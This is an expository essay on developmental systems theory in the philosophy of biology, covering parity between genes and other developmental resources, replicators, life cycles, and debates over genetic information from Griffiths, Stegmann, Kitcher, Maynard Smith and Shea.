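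Griffiths and Gray define the developmental system in terms of developmental outcomes that have an evolutionary explanation. People have thumbs because their ancestors had thumbs and did well with them, but no such history explains the scar on one person's hand. A resource belongs to the system if it helps to produce outcomes that evolution explains, and if evolution can also explain why the organism interacts with it. By this test, a child's developmental system includes milk and human speech, but not a singer who influenced a single generation, however strongly.

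A resource can pass the test regardless of who or what made it. In their later restatement of the theory, Griffiths and Stotz use the term "developmental niche" for the inherited surroundings an organism needs to develop, and their examples have quite different origins. Mothers produce breast milk. A male brush turkey, an Australian bird, builds the mound in which the eggs incubate. Young cowbirds need a flock with a certain social structure to develop normal behaviour, and that flock includes many birds besides their parents. Male scrub jays inherit territories from their fathers, but the land would be there whichever jay held it.

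Sunlight is at the far end of this range. Oaks do nothing to produce it, but they have evolved to grow towards it and feed on it, so an evolutionary account of their leaves has to mention it. Griffiths and Gray include such persistent resources on the same terms as the others. In 1994 they argued that building a nest, repairing an old one and moving into an existing tree hole are fundamentally similar, because evolution may explain why the bird uses the nest in all three cases.

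An opponent can accept that sunlight matters to leaves and still ask why it should count as part of the developmental system. On the usual view, an organism evolves and becomes adapted to its environment, which includes the sun. Even Waddington, who called an animal a developmental system in 1952, thought of that system as the combined activity of the animal's genes, built to cope with variation in its surroundings. To justify including persistent resources such as sunlight in the system, Griffiths and Gray had to show that such a resource could make the difference between a lineage's success and failure.

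### Thrushes and finches

Their cases come from imprinting, in which a young animal forms a lasting preference for some feature of its early surroundings. The mistle thrush, a songbird, lived in forests in parts of western Europe before it spread into parkland. Habitat imprinting is one possible explanation. If a few pairs nested in a park, their young would have become attached to that kind of place, returned to similar places to breed, and raised young with the same attachment.

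Suppose 990 pairs of thrushes breed in forest and 10 breed in parks, all with the same genes and the same ability to imprint. Each forest pair leaves on average one pair of descendants in the next generation, while each park pair leaves 1.2 because it feeds better. If imprinting never fails, after 25 generations there are still 990 forest pairs but about 950 park pairs. Park birds have gone from 1 per cent of the population to nearly half, although no allele has become more or less common.

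These numbers are invented, and the real birds' spread into new country might also have involved genetic change or simply more parks. The case is therefore suggestive evidence about thrushes at best. But the argument requires only that two lineages could differ in a persistent resource, pass on that difference without a difference in DNA, and leave different numbers of descendants because of it.

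Parasitic finches are a second case, with a clearer mechanism. The whydahs and indigobirds of Africa lay their eggs in the nests of other finches, which raise the chicks. Young males learn their host's song and later sing it. Young females grow up to prefer males that sing their host's song, and they look for nests of the host species. The association with a host therefore passes from mother to daughter through the nest where the daughter is raised. If a female lays in the nest of another species and her chicks survive, she may start a lineage with a new host.

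Critics could object that only the tendency to imprint evolves by natural selection, not the association it produces, and that this tendency may be entirely genetic. Griffiths and Gray replied in 1997 that populations with the same imprinting mechanism may still differ in fitness because of what they have imprinted on. In the thrush example, the tendency to imprint can't explain why the park birds multiplied faster, since the forest birds had it too. Griffiths and Gray added, as Griffiths and Stotz report, that much of a parasite's later evolution may follow from "the success of lineages with one relationship rather than another".

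The finches show how genetic change may follow a difference that was not genetic. In many of these species, the chicks have mouth markings that resemble those of their host's own chicks. The resemblance helps only with the right host, so selection could favour the genes behind it only after the lineage had come to depend on that host.

Still, imprinting can't do everything in evolution that DNA can. Only a few hosts are suitable for a finch lineage, so nobody would expect a complex organ to arise through a long series of small changes in host preference. The cases show that differences in a persistent resource can influence which lineages survive, but not that such differences could explain how the finch itself evolved.

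### The extended replicator

In 1996 Sterelny, with Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison, offered the developmental systems theorists a compromise. They agreed that correlation doesn't distinguish genes from other factors in development, and that parents pass on more than DNA. But they thought biologists could fit these facts into the account of evolution that Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull had developed, without adopting developmental systems.

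That account distinguishes two roles in evolution. Replicators are copied, and they produce vehicles, which help them multiply by interacting with the environment. In the standard case, genes are the replicators and organisms are the vehicles. Hull's term for the second role is "interactor". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* explains, Dawkins chose "replicator" because it is broader than "gene" and he wanted to leave room for other things that might play the same part. Sterelny, Smith and Dickison proposed that some non-genetic factors are replicators too, and that evolution results from competition among all the replicators.

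A pattern of DNA methylation is a reasonable candidate because cells copy it when they divide, it can differ between organisms, and if it passes to offspring and helps them, copies of it will become more common. Someone who accepts such examples gives up the claim that only genes carry inheritance, but can still distinguish what gets copied from what merely surrounds it. The compromise also excludes Elvis Presley and the sun, since neither gets copied when an organism develops.

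Griffiths and Gray rejected the offer because it leaves out persistent resources, such as the parks in which the thrushes breed. A replicator has to be copied, and it has to become more common than its rivals when it helps its bearers. A park meets neither condition, because the thrushes don't copy it and there are no more parks after 25 generations of successful park birds than there were at the start. Yet on Griffiths and Gray's view, the park helps to explain both how the birds develop and why their lineage did well.

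The relationship between thrush and park has become more common, so someone determined to keep the replicator framework might say that this relationship is the replicator. Griffiths and Gray called the idea of relationships as replicators, independent of the things related, a *reductio ad absurdum* of the replicator concept. A relationship can't exist or copy itself apart from the things it relates. For there to be another instance of this one, a new bird has to hatch, grow up in a park and become attached to it.

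Sterelny and his colleagues had the less strange option of treating the preference for parks as the replicator. A preference is a state of a bird's brain, birds with the preference tend to raise young that have it too, and it becomes more common as they prosper. The park is then just part of the environment. Whether this works depends on how strictly one defines "copy". The young bird acquires its preference from the park, not from its mother's brain, and would do so even if its mother had preferred forests all her life and landed in the park by accident. Mother and daughter resemble each other because both grew up in parks, and it is hard to describe how the resemblance recurs without mentioning the park.

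The absurdity is also greater on some versions of the replicator view than on others. Griffiths and Stotz acknowledge that by 1992 the American evolutionary biologist George C. Williams no longer thought of evolution as a competition among objects that copy themselves, but as the spread of some information at the expense of other information. They concede that his approach seems to allow for the replication of relationships. The 1997 argument is therefore good against the view that replicators are objects such as strands of DNA, but weaker against a view like Williams's.

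### Why the unit is a life cycle

Griffiths and Gray's own solution was to treat the life cycle, the whole series of events from conception to death, as the thing that gets copied. In their theory, one cycle causes another, with small changes, and the cycles linked in this way form a lineage. Evolution occurs when some variants of the cycle reproduce more successfully than others. The copying of genes is one of the events through which a cycle repeats itself.

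This removes the difficulty with parks and sunlight. A park does not have to be copied, because the recurring event is a young thrush becoming attached to a park. Hatching in a park, returning to it and breeding there are events in the life cycle of one lineage, and in the other lineage these events take place in a forest. Selection can explain why so many thrushes now breed in parks without having to explain why there are parks.

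Describing development as a life cycle also fits what Lehrman and Oyama had said about it better than an inventory of resources does. Lehrman insisted in 1953 that the interaction in development is between organism and environment, rather than between heredity and environment, and that the organism is different at each stage. An inventory would list the embryo's voice and the glands that produce a tadpole's thyroid hormone alongside the DNA, but it would not show that each of these is a product of earlier development. The developmental psychologists Donald Ford and Richard Lerner included this point in their formal version of DST in 1992, contrasting "static" interactionism with a "dynamic" kind in which the interacting things can change one another.

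Despite this gain, DST has trouble distinguishing one individual from another. For example, when host parents feed a finch chick alongside their own, their care belongs to both the finch's life cycle and the host's, yet the two cycles must still be told apart. Griffiths and Stotz say that DST needs an account of what makes a series of events one biological individual, and they look for it in the end or purpose of the process. A defender of replicators has less trouble here because a strand of DNA has fairly clear boundaries.

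### Does the evolutionary criterion let in too much?

The evolutionary criterion excludes Elvis Presley but includes some very large things. Gravity is part of the developmental system of any plant whose roots have evolved to grow downwards, and the sun is part of the system of nearly every plant. A system that contains the sun may not have a useful boundary. It is also unclear how far back the system extends, since each cause has earlier causes. Jays bury acorns, some of which grow into oaks, so the oak's system seems to include jays. It might then also include the insects that those jays ate as chicks.

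For Griffiths and Gray, something takes part in a developmental interaction only if it acts causally on the current state of the organism in a way that assists an evolved outcome. A jay meets this requirement when it pushes an acorn into the soil, but the insects acted only on the jay. Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes the insects and any other cause that affects the organism only through something else. It also makes including the sun less extravagant, because what enters the life cycle is the event of light falling on a leaf.

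The criterion also excludes causes that one might expect a theory of development to include. A fertiliser first used this year can double a plant's height, and thalidomide can prevent a child's arms from growing, but neither interaction has an evolutionary explanation. If a new mutation changes the shape of an embryo's hand, no history of selection explains that shape, so the criterion excludes the mutation too. It therefore treats new genes and new surroundings alike, which is consistent with parity, but it also means that a developmental system does not include every cause acting on an individual. A doctor who wants to know why a child's hand has an unusual shape needs those other causes as well.

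It also means that membership comes in degrees and can change over time. The first thrush to nest in a park did so by accident, but after many generations in which park birds did better than forest birds, parks were part of an evolved way of life. No particular year marks the change, and a biologist could not detect it by examining a single bird and its park. Biologists face similar questions when they ask when a trait became an adaptation, so this is not a special weakness of DST.

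Using selection to draw the system's boundary raises a more serious difficulty. Selection explains why oaks use sunlight, but not why the sun shines. It explains more about breast milk, because mothers produce milk, and milk has its particular composition, partly as a result of what milk did for earlier offspring. The same is true of many DNA sequences. Anyone who uses evolutionary history to decide what belongs to the system must therefore accept that selection has shaped some of the system's resources, while others were simply available. Sterelny, Smith and Dickison relied on a similar difference when they argued that only some developmental factors represent outcomes. Their argument was an early use of teleosemantics, the theory that what a sign was selected to do determines what it means.

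This difference counts against any version of parity on which all developmental resources are alike. It does not bring back the old division between genes and everything else, because the brush turkey's mound and the turkey's genes fall on the same side of it. Griffiths and Gray can reply that the difference concerns how a resource came to be there, not what the resource does once development is under way. The light reaching an oak's leaves, for example, is not an adaptation, but that makes no difference to how the oak grows.

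## What parity claims and what it does not, 1998 to 2012

Griffiths and Gray accepted that selection has shaped some developmental resources and not others, but they called genes and the other resources on a par. Critics reasonably asked what "on a par" meant, because DST seemed to be making either a trivial claim or a false one. Nobody disputes that a trait needs other things besides genes. But if parity means that genes do nothing in development that sunlight or food doesn't also do, it is false, because sunlight doesn't fix the order of amino acids in a protein.

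### The charge of triviality

The American philosopher Kenneth Schaffner discusses both readings. In *Genes, Behavior, and Developmental Emergentism*, Schaffner (1998) examined what he called the developmentalist challenge to the view that genes influence behaviour. He tested the challenge against research on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose nervous system biologists have mapped cell by cell. He summarised that research in eight rules that relate genes to behaviour through complex networks of neurons, which the environment also affects. He judged some parts of the challenge sound and others mistaken.

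In a passage that Stegmann quotes, Schaffner grants that genes are on a par with other molecules as "severally necessary and jointly sufficient conditions" for traits. This means that each is necessary and together they are enough, which is ordinary interactionism. Stegmann also finds in Schaffner's discussion the stronger claim that genes make no distinctive kind of contribution, which Weber later called the strong version of parity.

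Griffiths and the molecular biologist Robin Knight replied to Schaffner the same year in *What is the Developmentalist Challenge?* (1998), calling the strong reading a "strawman" parody of their position. They accepted that DNA functions differently from other resources, but denied that this difference justifies the "metaphysical distinctions" that biologists build on it. They compared DNA with the fatty membranes that enclose cells. Each has a distinctive and essential part in the chemistry of life, and nothing could realistically replace either. A cell also inherits its membranes, which serve as templates for new ones. Griffiths and Knight objected that biologists nonetheless credit DNA with information and control, and treat the membranes as only material support for reading it.

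The reply avoids the false claim, but it is no clearer than the phrase "metaphysical distinctions". If DNA and membranes do different things, a biologist may ask why that doesn't justify calling one of them the information. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) set out the developmental systems theorists' answer. The theorists argue that every account of information that fits genes also fits other causes, and that further attempts to draw the line, such as the idea that genes are copied "more directly", are mistaken or overstated. They conclude that genes are not a special class of "master molecules". This argument for parity depends on the failure of past attempts to draw a distinction, so a single successful one could overturn it.

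### Seven versions of parity

By 2012 supporters and critics were using "parity" for so many claims that Stegmann denied there was any such thing as "the parity thesis". He distinguished seven versions and judged each separately. He discusses, among others, the philosophers Lisa Gannett, Lenny Moss and Karola Stotz, as well as C. Kenneth Waters, a critic of parity.

| Version | Claim | Who holds it | Stegmann's verdict |
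|---|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | Development needs both genes and other factors | Nearly everyone, including critics of DST | True and uncontroversial |
| Causal indistinctness | Genes and other factors don't differ in what they contribute | No leading supporter of DST | False |
| Millean parity | All causes belong to one category, with no deep difference between a cause and a condition | Robert and Moss, as Waters reads them | Open, though he rejects part of Waters's case against it |
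| Millean capriciousness | In addition, practical interests alone decide which cause counts as "the" cause | Gannett | Implausible |
| No dichotomies | Genes and other factors don't form two kinds, with only genes carrying information, replicating and controlling | Griffiths, Gray and Knight | Depends on what "replicate" and "control" mean |
| Informational parity | Any sound account of information that applies to genes applies to other factors too | Griffiths, Gray, Knight and Sterelny | No counterexample so far, but some accounts admit very few other factors |
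| Distributive parity | Some non-genetic factor makes each kind of contribution that genes make, and the reverse | Nobody in full; Griffiths, Gray and Stotz come close | False as stated, partly right in weaker forms |

### Copying a strand of DNA

The differences between these claims are easier to see in DNA replication. Before a cell divides, it separates the two strands of its DNA and uses each as a template for a new partner. The base A pairs with T, and G pairs with C. An enzyme called DNA polymerase joins the new bases into a chain. If the old strand reads TACG, the new one reads ATGC. If a mutation changes the first T to G, the new strand begins with C instead of A. Replacing one polymerase molecule with another of the same kind does not change the sequence, but without any polymerase the cell cannot make the new strand.

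The cell needs both the template and the polymerase, so interactionism is true here. But causal indistinctness is false, because the two do different things. The template holds bases in place by pairing with them, while the polymerase speeds up the reaction that links them.

Millean parity is named after John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, who thought it "capricious" to single out one of an event's many causes as the real one and call the rest conditions. On this view, a biologist who claims that the template determines the new strand while the polymerase only assists has not found two kinds of cause in nature. Weber objected that parity is then no longer a finding about biology. If Mill is right, parity also holds between the flour and the oven used to make a loaf of bread, and no experiment on cells could count for or against it. Waters objected that "the" cause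 is usually the one whose actual variation accounts for the actual differences in the effect.

Gannett goes further than Mill's doctrine requires. She argues that practical concerns decide which cause scientists single out, and that molecular geneticists have a professional stake in choosing genes. Stegmann replies that ambitious enzymologists would then be equally free to call polymerase the cause of the new strand. But if someone asks why the new strand has an A at a certain position and not a C, even an enzymologist would have to cite the T opposite it, because polymerase links whichever base has paired with the template. The pairing rules are also part of the explanation, since under different rules the T would have paired with a different base. But the rules are the same at every position, while the template base varies. Stegmann concludes that biologists pick the factor that varies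 and explains the contrast they are interested in.

People can still choose which contrast to ask about. If one test tube contains new DNA and another contains none, the explanation may be that someone forgot to add polymerase to the second. But once the question is fixed, the answer depends on the facts, and for questions about sequence it is normally the template. Griffiths accepts this. He told Stegmann that templates alone determine the sequence of the product if there are no mechanisms such as RNA editing, in which the cell alters an RNA after making it.

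His concession doesn't refute the no-dichotomies view, which is about genes and non-genetic factors as whole groups. The polymerase does seem to belong with the supporting material, but it is only one of the non-genetic factors involved in copying DNA. Another is the methyl groups that the old strand may carry. After copying, an enzyme adds matching groups to the new strand, so the old methylation pattern guides the new one much as the old sequence guides the new sequence.

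It is unclear how much depends on this exception. Supporters of DST have also counted birdsong, nest sites and cell organelles as replicators, but Stegmann shares Weber's worry that such a broad use of the word groups together very different processes. In the stricter sense, a change in a replicator must pass to later generations and affect the phenotype. Most of the proposed examples fail this test, although a few cases of inherited methylation pass it. A biologist could respond by moving the boundary slightly, to separate DNA and its chemical marks from everything else. That would give up the claim that only genes are special but keep most of the older picture.

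The meaning of "control" is even less settled. In fruit flies, a gene called *eyeless* sets off a cascade of around 2,500 other genes that the eye needs, and biologists call it a master control gene. Stegmann thinks that if control means having a large effect of this kind, genes and the environment share it fairly equally. Some butterflies, for instance, develop different forms in different seasons.

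He contrasts this with how punched cards controlled an early automatic loom. The holes in the card determined what the loom did at each step, regardless of what it had done in the step before. A DNA template controls the order of bases in the same way, and it is an open question how many non-genetic factors have this kind of control.

Informational parity holds even in the copying case. Suppose a researcher fills many test tubes with free bases and polymerase and gives each a template of ten bases chosen at random. The new strand in each tube carries 20 bits about its template, 2 for each base. If she instead gives every tube the same template and adds polymerase to only half of them, whether a new strand forms carries 1 bit about whether polymerase was added. The amounts differ greatly, but the template and the polymerase are both sources of causal information, which is all that informational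 parity requires.

The claim is also conditional. If a sound account of information covers genes, it must also cover other factors. This could be true even if no sound account covers genes. To refute the claim, an opponent needs only one sound account that covers genes alone. Stegmann found none, but he pointed out that accounts based on what a factor evolved to do exclude nearly all of the environment, since neither the seasons nor air temperature evolved because of their effects on embryos. Griffiths wrote in 2001 that any defensible definition is "equally applicable" to genetic and non-genetic factors. A definition that covered every gene but only a handful of other things would be hard to call equally applicable to both.

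Distributive parity requires only that something non-genetic does a template's job somewhere, perhaps in another organism, so the polymerase itself need not act as a template. Stotz's examples of roles that cross the boundary give the idea some support: splicing factors help to determine the sequence of an RNA, and some RNAs act as enzymes. But the exchange is incomplete because, according to Stegmann, only molecules other than nucleic acids catalyse certain reactions that development needs, such as attaching phosphate groups. Weber listed 18 roles of DNA and thought that a few might be unique to it. For example, the loss of a single DNA molecule can kill a cell. He was more confident that nothing else combines all 18, and Stegmann agrees. A defender of gene privilege could reasonably say that genes were always special because of this combination.

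### Kitcher's defence of interactionism

Philip Kitcher doubts that resisting genetic determinism requires a parity thesis. In a 2001 essay on Lewontin, included in *In Mendel's mirror*, he argues that interactionism is enough. He takes determinism about a trait to be a claim about its norm of reaction, the range of outcomes that one genotype produces in different environments. In the crudest case, the outcome is the same in every environment. Huntington's disease, a fatal degeneration of the brain that typically begins between the ages of 30 and 50, comes close, because doctors knew of no environment in which carriers of the mutation who lived long enough would escape it. But some carriers die of something else first, so a definition that required the disease in every environment would fail. Kitcher prefers to treat determinism as a matter of degree and to use research to find the shape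 of each norm.

Kitcher argues that determinists go wrong by drawing nearly flat norms of reaction from poor evidence. With violent behaviour, for example, researchers know so little about which features of the environment matter that a tendency may look fixed only because they have never observed the conditions that would change it. He thinks better evidence would correct this mistake, and he sees no need for a new concept of the gene.

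He defends the usual methods with a principle of "causal democracy". When several factors produce an effect, researchers may study how the effect depends on any one of them while the others vary. The principle gives genes no privilege, so a researcher may compare genotypes across environments or, equally, study how a decaying inner city affects people of many different genotypes.

Kitcher also answers the objection about rotting acorns. He suggests that an allele can be "for" more roots if trees with it have at least as many roots as trees without it in every standard environment, and more in some. Acorns that rot have no roots whichever allele they carry, so they no longer count against the definition. He grants that biologists could use the same definition to say that a feature of the landscape is "for" a trait, and he welcomes this as an example of causal democracy.

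Kitcher agrees with Griffiths and Gray on more points than the tone of the dispute suggests. They say that the landscape could "code" for a trait, and he drops the word "code" as "a rhetorical flourish irrelevant to the discussion". Griffiths, however, thinks using the word causes most of the harm.

Kitcher's complaint that DST gives researchers nothing to use is partly about public persuasion. People want to know why some of them become addicted or violent, and geneticists have a definite way to start investigating. They can look for alleles that correlate with addiction, use these to trace the brain chemistry involved, and perhaps find a change in the environment that helps. A call for a new view of causation will sound vague in comparison, and the public may conclude that the critics have only outrage to offer.

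In *The Fearless Vampire Conservator*, Griffiths points to the existing tradition of developmental psychobiology, the experimental study of how behaviour develops. Its researchers change something in the laboratory and observe the effects, whereas behavioural geneticists mostly look for statistical patterns in existing populations. Griffiths cites a 1965 experiment in which rhesus monkeys raised without companions failed to show normal sexual behaviour as adults, which people had considered innate. He describes DST as an attempt to state the principles behind such work. He concedes that Kitcher's complaint has more substance when applied to the study of evolution.

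This is a good answer to the charge that no method exists, but it helps less with Kitcher's own examples, because researchers may not raise children in isolation to study violence. For human problems such as mental illness, Griffiths recommends research on the biochemistry of genes and the brain, which is close to what Kitcher recommends. A researcher who accepted causal democracy could also have done every experiment that Gottlieb did on ducklings. The two philosophers differ less about how to do research than about whether describing genes as information is harmful.

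### Does talk of blueprints make people determinists?

Griffiths thinks describing genes as instructions does harm, because an instruction keeps its meaning even when nobody obeys it. People see a supposed "gay gene" as this kind of instruction. If they think of a gene as the instruction "be intelligent", they will expect a good school to help a child follow it and a bad school to get in the way. They won't expect a change of school to reverse the gene's effect, so that children with the gene do worse than children without it. Yet the effects of genes can reverse in this way, as Lewontin showed in his argument about norms of reaction.

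Kitcher has a simpler explanation of why determinism persists. As Griffiths summarises his view, people prefer simple explanations and scientists find it hard to communicate complicated ones. Both accounts predict that determinism will be common, so its popularity isn't evidence for one over the other.

The most direct evidence Griffiths offers is a survey he and Stotz conducted in 1999 of 81 Australian biologists with doctorates. They asked each biologist to choose one of five short definitions of a gene, including "a carrier of heritable information" and "a resource for development". Those trained in developmental biology were much less likely to choose the first of these two than those trained in biochemistry or molecular genetics. When judging whether two sequences were the same gene, the developmental biologists were also more influenced by the context in which cells use the DNA.

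The pattern fits Griffiths's prediction, but he calls the result preliminary and doesn't claim it shows which idea promotes the other. Developmental biologists study the context of genes in their work, which could explain both results even if the metaphor had no influence.

Studies of the public give him less support. In *How the public understands genetics*, Condit (1999) gave 137 college students sample news articles about genetics and asked them what the "blueprint" metaphor meant. The largest group gave non-deterministic interpretations, and only a small minority gave discriminatory ones. This suggests that the word does not force a deterministic reading on everyone, though people may explain a metaphor sensibly when a researcher asks and still reason badly with it at other times. In *Believing in both genetic determinism and behavioral action*, Condit, Gronnvoll and colleagues acknowledge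 that studies disagree about whether talk of genetics produces deterministic responses. They interviewed 50 people and argued that the studies disagree partly because the same person can hold both of the beliefs named in the title.

Some researchers have compared metaphors for genes. Critics of "blueprint" have proposed "recipe" as a replacement, and Condit and Condit (2001), in *Blueprints and recipes*, discuss how deterministic the implications of each are. Parrott and Smith (2013), in *Defining genes using "blueprint" versus "instruction" metaphors*, studied how the choice between those two words affects belief in genetic determinism. Such comparisons can help a doctor or journalist choose a word, but they can't test Oyama's claim, because a blueprint, a recipe and an instruction all represent genes as information about an outcome. Even if two of these metaphors had very different effects,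 we still wouldn't know whether people would believe less in genetic determinism if nobody used informational language.

Other controlled studies varied what people learned about genetics rather than the metaphor. In *Behavioral Genetics, Population Genetics, and Genetic Essentialism* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 965 American adults to read either a control article or one of three news stories about behavioural genetics, one of which explicitly rejected determinism.

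Jamieson and Radick (2017), in *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum*, found that students' determinist views did not change on average during a standard university course that began with Mendel's work on inheritance. They suggested from this exploratory study that the usual emphasis on Mendel is a source of determinism that teachers could remove. Donovan, Weindling and colleagues (2024), in *Humane genomics education can reduce racism*, argue from a randomised trial that lessons in more complex genomics can protect students from essentialist beliefs about race.

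The work on teaching is consistent with Griffiths's practical proposal to tell the public more about how organisms develop. It is equally consistent with Kitcher's view, since he also thinks people need to understand better how causes interact. To decide between them, a researcher would have to give two groups the same facts in equally simple words, but describe the gene to one group as an instruction and to the other as a cause whose effect depends on its surroundings. Both groups would then estimate how much a new environment could change the trait. None of these studies makes that comparison, so the claim that informational language sustains determinism is plausible but unproven.

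### The versions still in dispute

Parity could still be true even if the metaphor were harmless, because how people reason about genes is separate from what genes do. Informational parity is the version most vulnerable to refutation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has recast parity as a weaker claim about representational content. The no-dichotomies view could still hold without informational parity if genes shared replication and control with other resources.

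Millean parity is harder to test. A measurement might show that DNA has far finer influence over its products than temperature has, but a follower of Mill could accept that result and still call both causes. The result would matter a great deal to anyone who denies that genes have a special kind of control. The weaker forms of distributive parity depend on experimental results, particularly on how often organisms pass on differences that are not in their DNA sequence and how many generations those differences last.

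## Defences of genetic information and the replies, 1995 to 2026

Since 1995, biologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of genetic information, any of which would refute informational parity if it were sound and applied only to genes. In most cases they concede that correlation alone can't distinguish genes from other developmental resources, and look for a further property of DNA that does.

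### Unlimited heredity

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry compared inheritance systems by how many different states each can pass on. A young bird can imprint only on a habitat that exists. They thought methylation could only leave existing genes on or off. DNA bases can follow one another in any order, and the strand can be any length. Ten bases allow about a million sequences, and twenty allow about a trillion. Human language is similar, because speakers can keep combining words into new sentences. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this unlimited heredity, and thought that only systems with it should count as coding for outcomes.

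Griffiths explains how their proposal could answer the source and channel argument, according to which an observer may treat any resource as the source of information by holding the others fixed. If only genes (and, in humans, culture) have enough states to signal the vast range of forms that evolution needs, there is an objective reason to call them the source and to treat everything else as part of the channel.

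Griffiths objects that the comparison is unfair to the other systems. Suppose cells could have 1,000 different genomes and 3 different arrangements of their membranes, and each combination produced a different organism. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry in effect credit the genes with all 3,000 possible organisms and the membranes with only the 3 possible with a given genome. One could just as well credit the genes with the 1,000 possible with the present membranes, and the membranes with the other 2,000. Griffiths chose membranes because existing ones serve as templates for new ones, so major changes in how a cell is divided up had to arise in the membranes and not in the DNA. Those changes helped to produce cells with a nucleus, in which changing one DNA base can have effects that it could never have in a bacterium.

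This is a good objection to dividing up the 3,000, but a fairer count varies one system while holding the other fixed. Varying the genome gives 1,000 results and varying the membranes gives 3, so the genome still makes far more results possible than the membranes do.

Griffiths also argues that unlimited heredity is more accurately a property of the whole developmental system than of DNA alone. A difference between two sequences matters to evolution only if the rest of the system responds to it. A stretch of ten codons has about 700 million billion possible sequences, leaving out stop signals, but these yield only about 10 trillion different amino acid chains because different codons can specify the same amino acid. If cells could use only two kinds of amino acid, the same stretch would yield 1,024 chains.

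The cell's machinery certainly affects how much of DNA's variety makes a difference to the result. But fixed machinery can't get more than two results from a switch with two positions, so the variety of DNA still sets the maximum number of results. Griffiths doesn't dispute that unlimited heredity is an important fact about DNA, but he denies that it makes the rest of the cell mere equipment for decoding.

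The line between limited and unlimited systems is also less sharp than it looks. If an organism could pass on a separate methylation state for each of 100 genes, there would be more than 10^30 possible patterns. Gray similarly suggests that combinations of inherited microbes, nest designs and habitat preferences may be numerous enough for selection to act on in fine steps. Experiments are needed to find out whether organisms pass on so many independent differences.

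### Information from natural selection

Maynard Smith later tried a different defence. In 1996 he defended talk of genetic information as "more or less in the spirit of information theory". By 2000 he accepted that information in this sense is not unique to genes. A child with the gene for achondroplasia will have short arms and legs, and a malnourished baby will be underweight, so genes and surroundings both carry information about growth.

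He now proposed that genes carry semantic information, which they get from natural selection. A black cloud carries information about rain, but "a cloud is not black because it predicts rain", whereas a DNA molecule has its particular sequence because of what that sequence did for earlier organisms. He compared selection to a programmer who changes a program at random and keeps the versions that do a task best. This is a form of teleosemantics, like Sterelny, Smith and Dickison's 1996 account. On this view, the haemoglobin variant that protects some people from malaria carries information about malaria resistance.

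The proposal deals well with thalidomide. Selection favoured human limb genes because they helped to produce working limbs, so when a child has stunted limbs, the genes' message has not been carried out. No part of the message concerns thalidomide, because no ancestor benefited from a response to it.

Griffiths replied in 2001 that selection has shaped more than genes. He argued that parents often apply methylation patterns to the DNA in their eggs or sperm, apparently to influence their offspring's development. If selection favoured these patterns for their effects, they carry information in Maynard Smith's sense. The same applies to the traces that imprinting leaves in a parasitic finch, and to the microbes that certain castes of an aphid inherit and need for a growth spurt. Griffiths is less sure about features of the landscape. Eucalypts and the pattern of bush fires in Australia evolved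 together, but it is unclear whether that pattern is part of any individual tree and can have a function for it.

Maynard Smith had also argued that genes are symbols, because a DNA sequence doesn't resemble the trait it helps to produce, just as a word doesn't resemble what it stands for. Godfrey-Smith objected that genes seem special here only because their remote effects are being compared with the immediate effects of everything else. The immediate effects of DNA are ordinary chemistry, and the remote effects of a hormone or a temperature are as arbitrary as those of a gene. Maynard Smith then added that a symbol works through a receptor that selection has shaped to give the signal one of many possible interpretations. Griffiths replied that insects that lay their eggs on the kind of plant they tasted as larvae have an evolved receptor for a chemical that would otherwise mean nothing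 to them, so a chemical other than DNA also meets this condition.

His last objection is that selection can't be the basis of the genetic code. The codon CCC codes for the amino acid proline even in DNA that has never been useful, and it would still do so if a biotechnologist inserted it believing it coded for leucine. Biologists fill in the codon table by finding out what cells do, and no discovery about past selection would make them change an entry.

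Maynard Smith could accept this and say that DNA carries two kinds of information, one about amino acids and another about whatever selection favoured it for. But he could then no longer use the genetic code, which nobody disputes, to support the second kind. Griffiths thinks much of the appeal of genetic information comes from conflating the two. He sets out a "very bad argument": there is a genetic code; developmental biologists speak of signals, switches and master control genes; therefore what flows through those switches is information written in the code. He found a similar argument in a university leaflet for a bioinformatics degree, which moved from codons to the stretch of DNA that "holds the instructions to grow a new arm".

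### A code for proteins and nothing further

Godfrey-Smith avoids this mistake by claiming only that genes code for the order of amino acids in proteins. As Shea (2011) explains in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*, Godfrey-Smith thinks informational language suits DNA only because the order of its codons corresponds precisely to the order of those amino acids. A gene may also affect height or temperament, but it doesn't code for them. Similarly, an order for a taller bookcase may cause the shop to send a second delivery man, though the order specifies only the bookcase.

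CCC is no problem for this view, because the correspondence holds regardless of the sequence's history. The view also comes closest to what an opponent of parity needs, because codons occur in DNA and its RNA copies but not in methylation patterns, membranes or nests. Shea points out that if this were what made genes special, even a weak version of parity would be false. He says the same of Stegmann's proposal that DNA contains instructions because the cell uses it as a template.

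The view can't support the idea that genes direct development. Griffiths also accepts the genetic code, and his parity thesis concerns information about developmental outcomes. Nor does the code cover everything that DNA does. For example, the stretch of DNA that controls the lactose genes in *E. coli* works by binding a protein, and no codon is involved. To explain when and where cells make their proteins, or why a hand has five fingers, an account of genetic information would have to cover more than the code.

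### Shea's inherited representations

Shea thinks developmental systems theorists should stop denying that genes carry semantic information and instead claim that some other things carry it too. His account, first published in 2007, is stricter than Maynard Smith's. A function produced by selection isn't enough to make something a sign, since selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood and the heart doesn't represent blood. Following the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, Shea adds that a sign needs a consumer, meaning a system whose function is to respond to a range of different signs with a range of different outputs. In honeybees, a standard example, different dances send the watching bees in different directions, and their flights succeed if there is food where they arrive. The dance therefore represents where the food is.

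Development would have to be the consumer of genetic information. But an embryo has only one genome, so it never has a range of genomes to respond to. Shea answers that the range appears over evolutionary time, as different members of a lineage develop different traits in response to different genomes.

Shea illustrates his account with African horseflies whose larvae live in muddy pools. Before it turns into a pupa, the larva drills two spirals through the mud in opposite directions, marking out a cylinder, and settles in the middle. When the pool dries up, the cracks in the mud run around the cylinder and miss the pupa. If selection favoured a gene because it led larvae to drill, and drilling helped because the mud cracks, then on Shea's account the gene has two contents. One is that the mud will crack, and the other is that the larva is to drill spirals. The first is false if the pool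 never dries, and the second goes unfulfilled if the larva has the gene but doesn't drill.

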